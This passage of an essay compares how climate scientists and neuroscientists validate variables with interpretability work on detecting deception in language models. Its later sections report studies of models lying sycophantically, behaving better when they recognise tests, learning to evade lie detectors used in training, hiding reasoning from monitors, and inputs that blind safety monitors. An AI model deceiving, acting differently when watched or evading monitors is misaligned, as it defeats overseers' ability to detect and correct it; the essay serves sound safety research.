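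Short-term effects also predicted long-term effects poorly. Before running year-long simulations with ACE2-ERA5, the team wrote down 41 predictions based on the six-hour responses, and 12 came true. In the first month, four of the six altered groups already resembled another group's pattern more than their own. Writing predictions down in advance takes little effort and prevents researchers from remembering only the successes.

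The effect of a targeted change was easier to distinguish from that of random changes in NeuralGCM, an emulator that became unstable after about four months. Halving six columns of weights that control high-altitude winds kept the emulator below the instability threshold for a year. With each of three random changes of the same size to the same columns, it failed within 110 days. The team had already traced the instability to those winds, and the intervention confirmed this diagnosis.

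### What carries over to language models

The weather results support several practices for language models. Sparse autoencoders can find a feature that matches a known concept much better than any single unit does, and changing that feature can affect the output as its label predicts. Researchers should choose the strength of an intervention on some cases and report the results on others, compare the intervention with simple methods that don't use the model's internals, and train more than one autoencoder before they name a feature.

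Meteorologists agree that blocking exists and have maps of it, so MacMillan and Ouellette could see that their features had missed it. If they had missed a concept without labels, nobody would have noticed. Failing to find a deception feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has no deceptive state.

Weather models can't provide evidence that a label such as "deception" is correct. Defining a cyclone also involves choices, since MacMillan and Ouellette used areas that people had marked on maps, while Liu and colleagues used the area where winds exceed 34 knots. But researchers can settle most disagreements about cyclones with satellite data and pressure readings, which exist independently of GraphCast. For deception, they usually have to infer the label from the language model's own answers or from the instructions they gave it. A cyclone is also part of the world that GraphCast describes,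 so a cyclone feature is more like a language model's feature for a lying character in a story than one for the model's own lies.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using data from stroke patients as an external standard for judging which computations in a language model are essential. Strokes reveal which parts of the brain people need for language, and the location of the damage predicts over 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term language loss. Such data could be useful for studying grammar or word-finding, but they have two problems described in earlier sections. Stroke damage follows the arteries, and a brain region can be necessary for an ability without being the part that carries it out. The data also provide no labels for deception.

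Withholding the labels would make this more realistic practice for detecting deception. One team could receive GraphCast's activations without any storm records, name the features it thinks are important, and write down its predictions of what changing them will do. Another team could then use the records to count how many storms, atmospheric rivers and blocking events the first team had found, and how many of the names it was confident about were wrong.

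## Checking that a variable holds under new conditions

A blind test on GraphCast would show whether a team can find the right variables in one model and one set of weather records, but some variables fail only later. Climate scientists and neuroscientists have accepted several variables on good evidence, then revised, split or abandoned them because the record grew longer, background conditions changed or someone collected a much larger sample. Language models and their uses change faster than the Pacific climate, because developers keep retraining the models and users keep finding new things to ask.

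### The Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation

The surface of the North Atlantic was relatively warm around 1940, cool around 1980 and warm again around 2000. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups argued that such swings were part of a natural cycle of 50 to 70 years. The evidence looked good. Two climate models produced a similar cycle without any outside influence in runs of 1,000 and 1,400 years, and tree rings and other natural records suggested that the cycle went back centuries. The climate scientist Michael Mann, who had found some of this evidence, named the cycle the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation in an interview in 2000. Many researchers attributed it to changes in the ocean circulation that carries warm water north.

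Mann later changed his mind. Mann, Steinman and Miller (2020), in *Absence of internal multidecadal and interdecadal oscillations in climate model simulations*, searched for the cycle in 44 control runs, which hold greenhouse gases, pollution and volcanic activity constant. El Niño's rhythm of three to seven years showed up clearly, but no multidecadal cycle did. In 118 runs that included the historical changes in these influences, a cycle of about 50 years appeared, as in the real data. The real Atlantic and the two models they examined closely all peaked near 1940 and 2000. A natural cycle would be at a different point in each run, so something outside the ocean must have set the timing.

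Removing the long-term trend from the data, a common processing step, can make such outside influences look like a cycle. Suppose greenhouse gases warm the ocean, sulphur pollution cancels the warming between 1940 and 1980, and the warming then speeds up. If a researcher subtracts the best-fitting straight line, the remaining temperatures rise until about 1940, fall until about 1980, and then rise again.

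| Year | Temperature (°C) | Straight line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1940 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1980 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2020 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The differences look like a cycle with warm peaks in 1940 and 2020, although the temperature never oscillated. *On forced temperature changes, internal variability, and the AMO* (2014) tested some of the procedures from earlier studies on artificial histories in which the natural part was known. These procedures exaggerated the natural part's size and got its timing wrong.

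Industrial pollution could not explain the cycle in the tree rings, which predates that pollution. *Multidecadal climate oscillations during the past millennium driven by volcanic forcing* (Mann, Steinman and colleagues, 2021) examined 16 simulations of the years 1000 to 1835. Twelve had a peak in variability at periods of 50 to 70 years. Mann and colleagues attribute the peak to large volcanic eruptions, which cool the climate for some years and in those centuries happened to come a little over half a century apart on average.

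### Replies on the Atlantic

The dispute isn't over. *North Atlantic Sea Surface Temperature Variability* (He, Patrizio and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither natural variability nor outside influences fully explain the temperature swings. The simplest reply to Mann is that the control runs may lack the cycle because the models are wrong. The models' natural swings in the Atlantic are weaker and less persistent than the observed ones. The swings that outside influences produce in the models are also too weak, and their spatial pattern fits the observations less well than the pattern of natural variability.

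There is also a natural explanation that involves no cycle. In 2015, Amy Clement and colleagues analysed climate models in which a motionless layer of water replaces the ocean, and still found slow swings in the Atlantic. The water stores heat, so each year's temperature T retains a fraction r of the previous year's, and random weather adds to it:

T(n) = r T(n−1) + noise

If r is close to 1, such a series can stay warm or cold for decades without following a regular cycle. He and his colleagues think these models probably leave out important ocean processes, but researchers disagree about whether those processes strengthen or damp the swings.

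Liang, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic Multidecadal Variability since 1850 is largely externally forced*, used seven sets of simulations. The runs in each set share a model and outside influences but start from slightly different states. Averaging the runs in a set removes most of the natural variability. If 100 runs each have independent natural swings of 0.2 °C, the average retains swings of only 0.02 °C. In one set, the average still followed observed Atlantic temperatures closely (R² = 0.84 with a standard temperature record and 0.93 with a newly corrected one). The corrected record is warmer for 1900 to 1920, so part of the well-known cold phase may come from measurement errors.

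These figures are less impressive than they look, because the record contains only two or three swings and Liang and colleagues smoothed it over ten years. They also found that models with strong natural variability matched the observations worse, even in their best runs. They take this as evidence for outside influences, but the mismatch could also arise if those models simulated natural variability badly.

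I think the evidence against a regular natural cycle is strong, but how much of the variability is natural is still an open question. Many researchers now use the term "Atlantic Multidecadal Variability", which doesn't imply a cycle. The cause matters for forecasts because a natural cycle would soon cool the Atlantic, whereas a response to outside influences will depend on future emissions.

### The Pacific Decadal Oscillation

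The Pacific Decadal Oscillation is the first principal component of sea surface temperature in the North Pacific. In the 1990s, some researchers thought that it might be a single physical mode. Newman, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *The Pacific Decadal Oscillation, Revisited*, describe a consensus that it is a sum of several processes with similar spatial patterns. A simple model of its yearly value is

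PDO(n) = r PDO(n−1) + a ENSO(n) + noise

where ENSO is an index of El Niño and a is the strength of its influence. Over decades, random weather, El Niño and changes in the ocean currents each contribute about a third of the variance. As in the dispute about the Arctic Oscillation, the leading pattern need not correspond to one mechanism.

Like total cholesterol, such a sum can be a useful summary but a poor choice of causal variable. Suppose the index is P = E + L, where E comes from El Niño and L from local weather, and that rainfall somewhere rises by 1 for each unit of E but does not depend on L. If E and L are independent with a variance of 1 each, the best prediction is that rainfall rises by 0.5 for each unit of P. If the variance of L grows to 3, the predicted rise falls to 0.25. Someone who treated P as the cause would conclude that its effect had halved, although El Niño's effect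 on rainfall had not changed. Newman and colleagues warn that many supposed effects of the oscillation may likewise be caused by processes that also drive the oscillation.

Relying on a single index can also lead researchers to see a distinct event where there may not have been one. When the index changed sign abruptly in 1976/77, researchers described a shift in the state of the whole Pacific, but adding up a few slow random processes can produce similar jumps. The North Pacific also cooled more strongly across 1969/70 than across 1976/77, yet researchers don't usually count the earlier change as a shift.

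Even the list of processes may be incomplete. In *Human Emissions Drive Recent Trends in North Pacific Climate Variations* (2025), Klavans, DiNezio and colleagues argue for a large human contribution. They found that industrial aerosols were the main driver from 1950 to 1980 and greenhouse gases after that, according to E&E News' *Global warming changed the Pacific — and brought drought to the western US*. In *Multidecadal temperature variability in the Community Earth System Model Last Millennium Ensemble* (2025), Fernandez, Steinman and colleagues found considerable natural variability in the North Pacific before industrialization, unlike in the Atlantic. Both results can be right if the mix of causes has changed.

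### Types of El Niño and a moving baseline

El Niño has done much better in these tests, but researchers have had to split it by where the warming is strongest. In 2006, K. Krishna Kumar and colleagues reported that El Niños whose warming peaks in the central Pacific are more likely to bring drought to India than those whose warming peaks in the east. A single El Niño variable is therefore too coarse for predicting Indian rain, although Chalupka and colleagues found that it is a natural unit in the relation between Pacific winds and temperatures.

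One way to separate the types, which Panahi and Bracco use alongside rotated components, starts from the temperature anomalies in an eastern box (N₃) and a central box (N₄). When both have the same sign, the indices are

eastern type = N₃ − 0.4 N₄

central type = N₄ − 0.4 N₃

An event with 2 °C in the east and 1 °C in the centre scores 1.6 on the eastern index and 0.2 on the central index, so it is clearly eastern. An event with 1.5 °C in both regions scores 0.9 on each index. Mixed cases like this are a reason to use both numbers rather than force every event into a category.

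The baseline has changed too. The traditional Niño index compares the central Pacific with a 30-year average, which lags behind as the oceans warm. According to WMO, the tropics are warming by about 0.11 °C per decade, which adds up to about 0.3 °C over 30 years, while the American threshold for El Niño is only 0.5 °C. The relative index that the United States now uses corrects for this:

relative index = (Niño 3.4 anomaly − average anomaly of the tropics) × scaling factor

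Suppose the Niño 3.4 region is 0.3 °C below its old normal and the tropics as a whole are 0.4 °C above theirs. The traditional index is −0.3, which counts as neutral. Subtracting the tropical anomaly gives −0.7, which counts as La Niña if the scaling factor is close to 1. *New NOAA El Niño Southern Oscillation Index Supports Drought Early Warning* (2026) reports that the winter of 2024–25 was neutral by the old index and a La Niña by the new one. NOAA's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) also lists three weak El Niño winters that no longer qualify, including 2014–15 and 2019–20, and lowers the peak of the 2023–24 El Niño from +2.1 to +1.5 °C.

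The change makes physical sense because tropical air rises and produces rain where the sea is warm compared with the rest of the tropics, so uniform warming doesn't act like an El Niño. WMO reports that the new index explains about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in rainfall in eastern Australia and the southern United States, in the seasons when El Niño affects those regions most. But El Niño itself warms other tropical seas, so subtracting their average removes some of the signal, and the scaling factor restores only its overall size.

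### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists also look for variables that hold across models. An emergent constraint is a relation, across many climate models, between something measurable today and future warming. Suppose the models' warming y, in °C, follows y = 1 + 2x, where x is a property of present-day clouds. If satellites measure x as 1, the relation predicts 3 °C of warming.

The relation may be accidental. With 20 independent models and 1,000 candidate measurements, about one measurement will correlate with future warming at 0.68 or more by chance. The relation may also depend on something the models have in common. If the true relation is y = 1 + 2x + z, and z is zero in every existing model, nobody can discover z from these models. The constraint will fail in a new generation of models where z varies.

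In 2020, Manuel Schlund and colleagues ran this kind of test on 11 constraints on climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). Most of the constraints were based on the CMIP5 generation of models, and the team applied them to the next generation, CMIP6. Nearly all the relations weakened, many of them by a lot. The estimated ranges for climate sensitivity widened by 51% on average, and the best estimates rose by 12%. Schlund and colleagues think the main reason was probably a change in how the models represent clouds.

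A constraint on snow did better. When snow melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and warms further. In 2006, Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed that models in which this feedback is strong each spring also have a strong feedback under global warming. The relation held in the next two generations of models, and it has an obvious mechanism. In 2018, Peter Caldwell and colleagues examined 19 constraints on climate sensitivity and found that the original explanation held up for only four. They questioned the credibility of six, and another six had no testable explanation.

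In 2019, Hall and colleagues recommended calling a constraint "proposed" until researchers have verified its mechanism and tested it on models that weren't used to find it. This seems a good rule for features in networks too, because the label "deception feature" sounds equally certain before and after testing.

### Inferring a mental state from a brain region

Neuroscientists often find that a task activates a region and later read the activity backwards, as a sign of the mental process. In 2006, Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference and measured how weak it can be. He used a database of brain scans to study Broca's area, a region in the frontal lobe known for its role in speech. It was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). With L for language and A for activity in the region, Bayes' rule gives

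P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

Seeing the activity raises the probability of language to 69% if it was 50% beforehand, but only to 20% if it was 10%.

A 2011 newspaper article made a much more blatant error. It inferred that people love their iPhones from the fact that the phones activated the insula, which the author associated with love. Poldrack and more than 40 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

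In 2014, Florian Hutzler defended reverse inference by arguing that researchers usually know which task a person is doing. The task rules out many alternatives, so the same brain activity can be much stronger evidence within that task than across the whole database. This is a fair reply, but it only helps with tasks that researchers have already studied.

### Samples of thousands

A region can also be correctly named but relate to behaviour far more weakly than it first appeared. In 2022, Scott Marek and colleagues analysed scans of about 50,000 people, compared with about 25 in a typical study, to see how differences in brain structure and activity relate to traits such as intelligence or mental health. The median correlation was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

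With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so if the true value is 0.1, every significant result exaggerates it at least fourfold, and some have the wrong sign. Journals that favour significant results will then publish many large effects that later studies can't reproduce. Marek and colleagues concluded that such research needs thousands of people.

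Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager replied in 2023 that this depends on the method, because models that combine many brain measurements can give replicable results for some traits with a few hundred people, provided that researchers test them on people outside the training data. Marek's group answered that this is true only of the strongest associations. The original conclusion also doesn't apply to experiments that change something and measure the same person before and after. Effects in those experiments can be much larger, so small studies can be sound.

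### Checks for a feature in a network

To check for **a shifted baseline**, researchers should test the variable on later checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved further into its training. Suppose a feature averages 1 on ordinary texts and 3 on lies, so researchers set an alarm at 2. If further training raises all the feature's values by 1.5, ordinary texts will average 2.5 and set off the alarm too. Subtracting the new average on ordinary texts corrects for this, as the relative Niño index does for the Pacific. But if the new checkpoint has also started to lie in ordinary texts, subtraction will hide some of that change, so researchers should report the raw values as well. Sometimes the feature itself no longer fits the new checkpoint. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also worked on its chat version, but not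 for one of the three models they tested.

**Mixed causes** are easier to detect when a feature is tested in other languages. A feature may respond partly to a concept and partly to certain English words. Translation changes the words but mostly preserves the concept. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found features in a larger model for ideas such as "opposite" that were active in English, French and Chinese. Researchers should also repeat the intervention in each language, since a feature can respond to a concept in every language but affect the output in only one. Translation can't separate a lie from the instruction to tell it, because the two occur together in every language.

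**Small samples** can be hard to notice because prompts are so cheap. Suppose researchers generate 5,000 prompts from 20 templates, and results within a template correlate at 0.2. The effective number of independent prompts is

5,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.2) ≈ 98

since each template yields 250 prompts. More prompts from the same templates would barely help, but new templates by other people would. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is the number of models. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 in 2024 that differed only in their random seeds, and found that just 1 to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in all of them. Researchers should therefore look for the same effects in other models, and not for the same unit.

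To check for **a wrong name**, researchers can test the feature on new prompts where rival names predict different results. If a supposed deception feature is also active when the model writes about crime, "crime" may be the better name. Researchers can also remove an outside influence, such as an instruction to play a role, as in the control runs for the Atlantic. If the activity disappears, the feature probably reflected the instruction rather than a lasting tendency of the model.

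Even if a feature is named correctly, we need Poldrack's calculation to know how often its alarms will be right. If a feature is active in 90% of lies and 5% of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

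## Looking for deception and similar concepts in language models

Published experiments cover every step of finding a variable that tracks whether a language model is stating something it takes to be false, from collecting examples to testing candidate variables under new conditions. But the experiments used different models, kinds of lie and candidates, and no single candidate has yet passed every test. It is also unclear whether a single such variable exists.

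### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed an argument for expecting one. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a short summary of a complicated system is enough to predict nearly everything the system affects at a distance. If X is the detailed state, F(X) the summary and Y something far away, then

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | F(X))

The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that very different learners, including people and neural networks, settle on the same summaries. Temperature, for example, is about the same in every corner of a room, so it can be measured in many places, and anyone who has to predict what the air conditioner will do has a reason to learn it. Unlike a causal partition, which is defined for one chosen effect, a natural abstraction is supposed to be useful for predicting almost all distant effects.

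If falsehood is a natural abstraction, several layers of a network should carry information about whether a statement is false, and different models should represent that information in similar ways. Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, with no others arbitrarily close by, in which case a few good examples would be enough to pick out the right one.

Critics mostly accept that useful summaries exist but doubt that they are unique. For example, some traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to maps, mistook this island for an emergency refuge. Both navigating this way and navigating by map get boats to their destination. A learner with limited memory must also drop some information, and what it keeps depends on what it needs. Human concepts such as justice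 may depend on instincts that a network doesn't share. The main theorems concern infinitely large systems, and the hypothesis has had few direct experimental tests. Wentworth has accepted several of these criticisms, including the one about infinite systems.

Deception is probably a harder case than temperature. Representing dishonest characters helps a model predict text, but it is less obvious why the model would represent its own false statements in the same way.

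### One word for several mechanisms

"Deception" may combine several variables, as total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which means saying something true in a misleading way. Each can occur with or without a goal. A model might leave out a caveat because training rewarded short answers, or because the caveat would interfere with its goal. An omission contains no false statement, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss it.

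*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats deception as requiring both an intention to deceive and deceptive behaviour, and proposes a measure for each. According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work doesn't separate intentional deception from hallucination, where a model makes something up without meaning to mislead.

It therefore seems best to start with a narrow effect, such as a false answer to a question that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. Researchers could later test whether other kinds of deception share the same internal state. For example, they could copy the activations from a case of strategic omission into a prompt where the model might fabricate something, and check whether fabrication becomes more likely. If it doesn't, strategic omission and fabrication belong in different groups.

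### Collecting lies and honest answers

The choice of examples can easily determine the result. In *Rift* (2026), a probe learned to separate honest answers from lies in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on history separated the two perfectly in the other subjects. But the lies followed the same template in every subject. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this template, and perfect transfer between subjects can't rule that out. A stricter test would train the probe on one format of lie and test it on another.

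A probe may also detect what the model is about to say. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, could read a model's "true" or "false" answer from its activations whether it was told to be honest or to deceive. Principal component analysis separated honest from deceptive cases in curated data but failed on more complex data. A few sparse autoencoder features changed sign when the instruction was to deceive. The team didn't intervene on these features, so the features could just be responding to the instruction.

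In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected lies that they had not instructed a model to tell. They first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. Then they repeated each question with a short biography of the user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics, and the answer that this user preferred. They kept cases where the model switched to the user's answer. They compared these with cases that had the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, where the model kept its own.

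These examples avoid the usual confusion between lying and following an instruction to deceive, but they may not all be lies. An expert's opinion is evidence, so it may have changed the model's belief. The model would then no longer believe its answer was false, and a lie detector should not flag it. Asking the model in the same conversation what it would tell someone else could help distinguish flattery from a real change in belief.

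### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers in several scenarios, including one where the model conceals insider trading. They still considered such probes too fragile to rely on.

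Ying and colleagues examined this fragility in the same model. They wrote or adapted five sets of true and false statements, about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added the sycophantic answers and an "expectation-inverted" set, whose prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this last set, they count true statements as lies because the user has asked for false ones. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer.

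| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Over 0.95 |
| One of the five statement sets | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five statement sets | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on any of the five statement sets worked well on the other four, so they had learned more than the vocabulary of one subject. Their failure on expectation-inverted lies is harder to interpret. If lying means stating something the speaker believes is false, a true statement isn't a lie even when the user wanted a false one. A probe that tracked literal falsehood would score near 0 on this set because the labels are reversed, and a probe that tracked disobedience would score near 1. The actual scores were not close to either value.

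To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the directions that the probes had learned. For probes with weights u and w, they used

similarity = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose u = (1, 3) and w = (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted similarity is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because real activations hardly vary along the coordinate where the probes disagree.

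The weighted measure predicted transfer between data sets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one). This is less surprising than it sounds because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data well and the other gives similar scores, the other must also do well. The calculation also requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so researchers can't use it to predict transfer to a kind for which they have no examples.

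Training on all the sets together produced a probe that worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions worked across the sets, and the first was 85% accurate on logic and 100% accurate on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked well on one set and barely better than chance on the rest.

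Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions coexist, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models have a single direction for truth. But a probe can construct a general direction by adding up specific ones, so finding a general direction doesn't show that the network itself uses a single variable. For detection, they recommend training on data as varied as possible, and they warn that new kinds of deception may still be missed.

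Restricting the probe could also help it generalize. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats transfer as a problem of choosing which part of the activation space a probe should use. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes probes that target the character the model is playing, on the hypothesis that one such state underlies deception in many settings. This state would be a good macro-variable if it exists, but a persona probe could also flag a model that is openly writing dialogue for a liar.

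### Sparse autoencoders and text-only monitors

Results so far don't suggest that sparse autoencoder features are less likely than probes to pick up accidental correlates, even though training finds the features without labels. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared both methods at recognizing harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on requests unlike those in their training data. No single autoencoder feature was adequate. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests.

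In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods more broadly, on 113 data sets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on a particular data set, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. The DeepMind team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Autoencoders may still be useful for suggesting a variable that nobody thought to label, but when researchers already have labels, a simple probe is the baseline that other methods need to outperform.

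Both methods also need a comparison with a monitor that only reads the conversation. If the text reveals the lie, a detector can score well without learning anything from the activations. In 2025, Avi Parrack and colleagues therefore measured how much existing deception probes helped such a monitor, and found weak but encouraging improvements. This baseline complements the null models with shuffled labels by testing whether a probe adds anything to what a reader can see.

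### Changing truth directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses its truth directions. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after shifting the activations along each direction. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by an average of 0.05, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. It combined factual truth with sycophancy, and the specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm.

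A direction can therefore work well for detection but poorly for control. Similarly, in human vision, Hu and colleagues found that researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people will categorize the object.

Effects of 5 to 7% are small and should be compared with the effects of random directions before drawing conclusions. The questions also gave the model no reason to lie, so the experiment tested its confidence in facts. A more direct test would include both lies and honest mistakes. Turning down a variable for lying should replace the lies with true answers and leave the mistakes unchanged.

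### Character traits and emotions

Researchers have found clearer effects for character traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they averaged a model's activations when it was told to show the trait and subtracted the average when it was told to avoid it. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the model show the trait. After further training, the change in how strongly a model showed a trait correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how far its activations had moved along that trait's direction.

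In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues recorded models playing 275 roles and applied principal component analysis to the average activations. The first component ran from roles that resemble an ordinary assistant to roles that don't. Principal component analysis always finds a first component, so finding one is little evidence of a causal variable. But when the team kept the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that tried to change their character. This makes a causal variable plausible, although "assistant" may still combine several traits.

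An intervention on an emotion direction can work one way and fail the other. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted activations along a line from joy to anger. Three raters who didn't know which text was which all agreed that the emotional tone had changed as intended. The joyful text remained fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled swearing. Passing through a neutral state on the way to anger produced better-formed words, but the text was still incoherent. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the model uses this direction for joy than for anger, since garbled swearing could come from pushing activations outside their normal range.

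For deception, these experiments mean that researchers can change a broad tendency without first finding a complete mechanism, but they don't show whether a particular false answer was a lie. Increasing the "sycophancy" direction in a model might make it knowingly flatter the user, or it might make it easier to convince.

### Recognizing a test

A model that recognizes a test might be honest during it and deceptive elsewhere. Researchers would then collect the wrong examples, so a variable for whether the model thinks it is being tested matters in any study of deception. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the DeepMind team's change of direction, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model often remarked that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often,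 so its good behaviour in tests had depended partly on recognizing them.

A model's activations can also represent that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates activations into text to look for such cases. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a written explanation, and another turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Both copies first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which helps keep the explanations readable. Further training then reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖², so the explanation has to preserve information about h. This second stage raises the share of variance explained from about 0.3 or 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

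For Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations more often mentioned being tested during tests than during real conversations. Making a test more realistic reduced these mentions. This comparison is a reasonable substitute for a direct measurement of the model's beliefs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't have. But an explanation could also mention a test because the conversation looks artificial, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested.

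The explanations sometimes contain false details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more reliable. Researchers can also edit an explanation and convert the change into an intervention. In one case, Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse. The ending changed to fit the edit about half of the time. Translation into text is therefore a promising source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs a separate test.

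### Retraining and training against a probe

A variable may change when developers continue to train the model. Ying and colleagues tested probes trained on statements about definitions, facts, logic and fiction. The probes detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in a 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the version trained to be an assistant. Some changes do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can carry over to a distilled model, one trained on another model's outputs, even though its activations have rotated.

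If developers also use the probe in training, the model may learn to avoid alarms while still lying. Suppose a probe adds two activations, z₁ for the model's judgment that its statement is false and z₂ for an evasive style. Honest answers have the values (0, 0) and lies (1, 1), and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 1.5. If training penalizes alarms, lowering z₂ to 0.4 prevents them even if the model still lies. If lies earn a higher reward, training will tend to favor this solution. A probe that reads only z₁ is safer, but training could move the same information to a direction the probe doesn't read.

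In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested how language models behave when a lie detector influences which answers are rewarded during training. When the training method explored many new answers, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. Other models became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because a strong penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Training with a detector can therefore make models honest, but that detector is no longer independent evidence of success, so developers need another one that wasn't used in training to check the result.

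### One deceptive answer in 10,000

Even a stable probe may be hard to use if deceptive answers are much rarer than the one in 1,000 assumed in the previous section. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged answers, or about 0.9%, would be deceptive.

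Catching every lie would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 1%, so reducing false alarms matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the probe could flag only about one honest answer in 11,000. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test the probe on about 33,000 honest answers that resemble real use, without a false alarm.

A second check on the flagged answers helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% would be real. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different method, for instance questioning the model again or having a person investigate.

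The total number of alarms is also an unreliable measure of how common lies are. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1% because users start asking different questions, someone who still assumes 1% will estimate that 0.12% of answers are deceptive, twelve times the true figure.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base its monitors for models in use on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning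 of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Differences from storms and brains

Neural networks are easier to study than the Pacific or a brain because researchers can rerun them exactly and intervene on them with little effort. But researchers who look for deception have no standard measure like the Niño 3.4 index. Although climate scientists disagree about thresholds and baselines, they can all calculate the index from the same temperatures. Two teams that define deception differently may label the same answer differently, in which case their detectors' scores can't be compared.

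A model can also change in response to a probe, whereas the Pacific doesn't change in response to the index. Neuroscience offers a closer parallel. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used brain scans to detect when people concealed that they recognized a date. The method identified everyone correctly until participants learned a simple trick that included imperceptibly moving a finger or toe when they saw certain irrelevant dates, after which accuracy fell to 33%. Attackers can find similar tricks for networks. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues designed inputs that often reduced the share of harmful cases a monitor caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with harmful requests 90% of the time.

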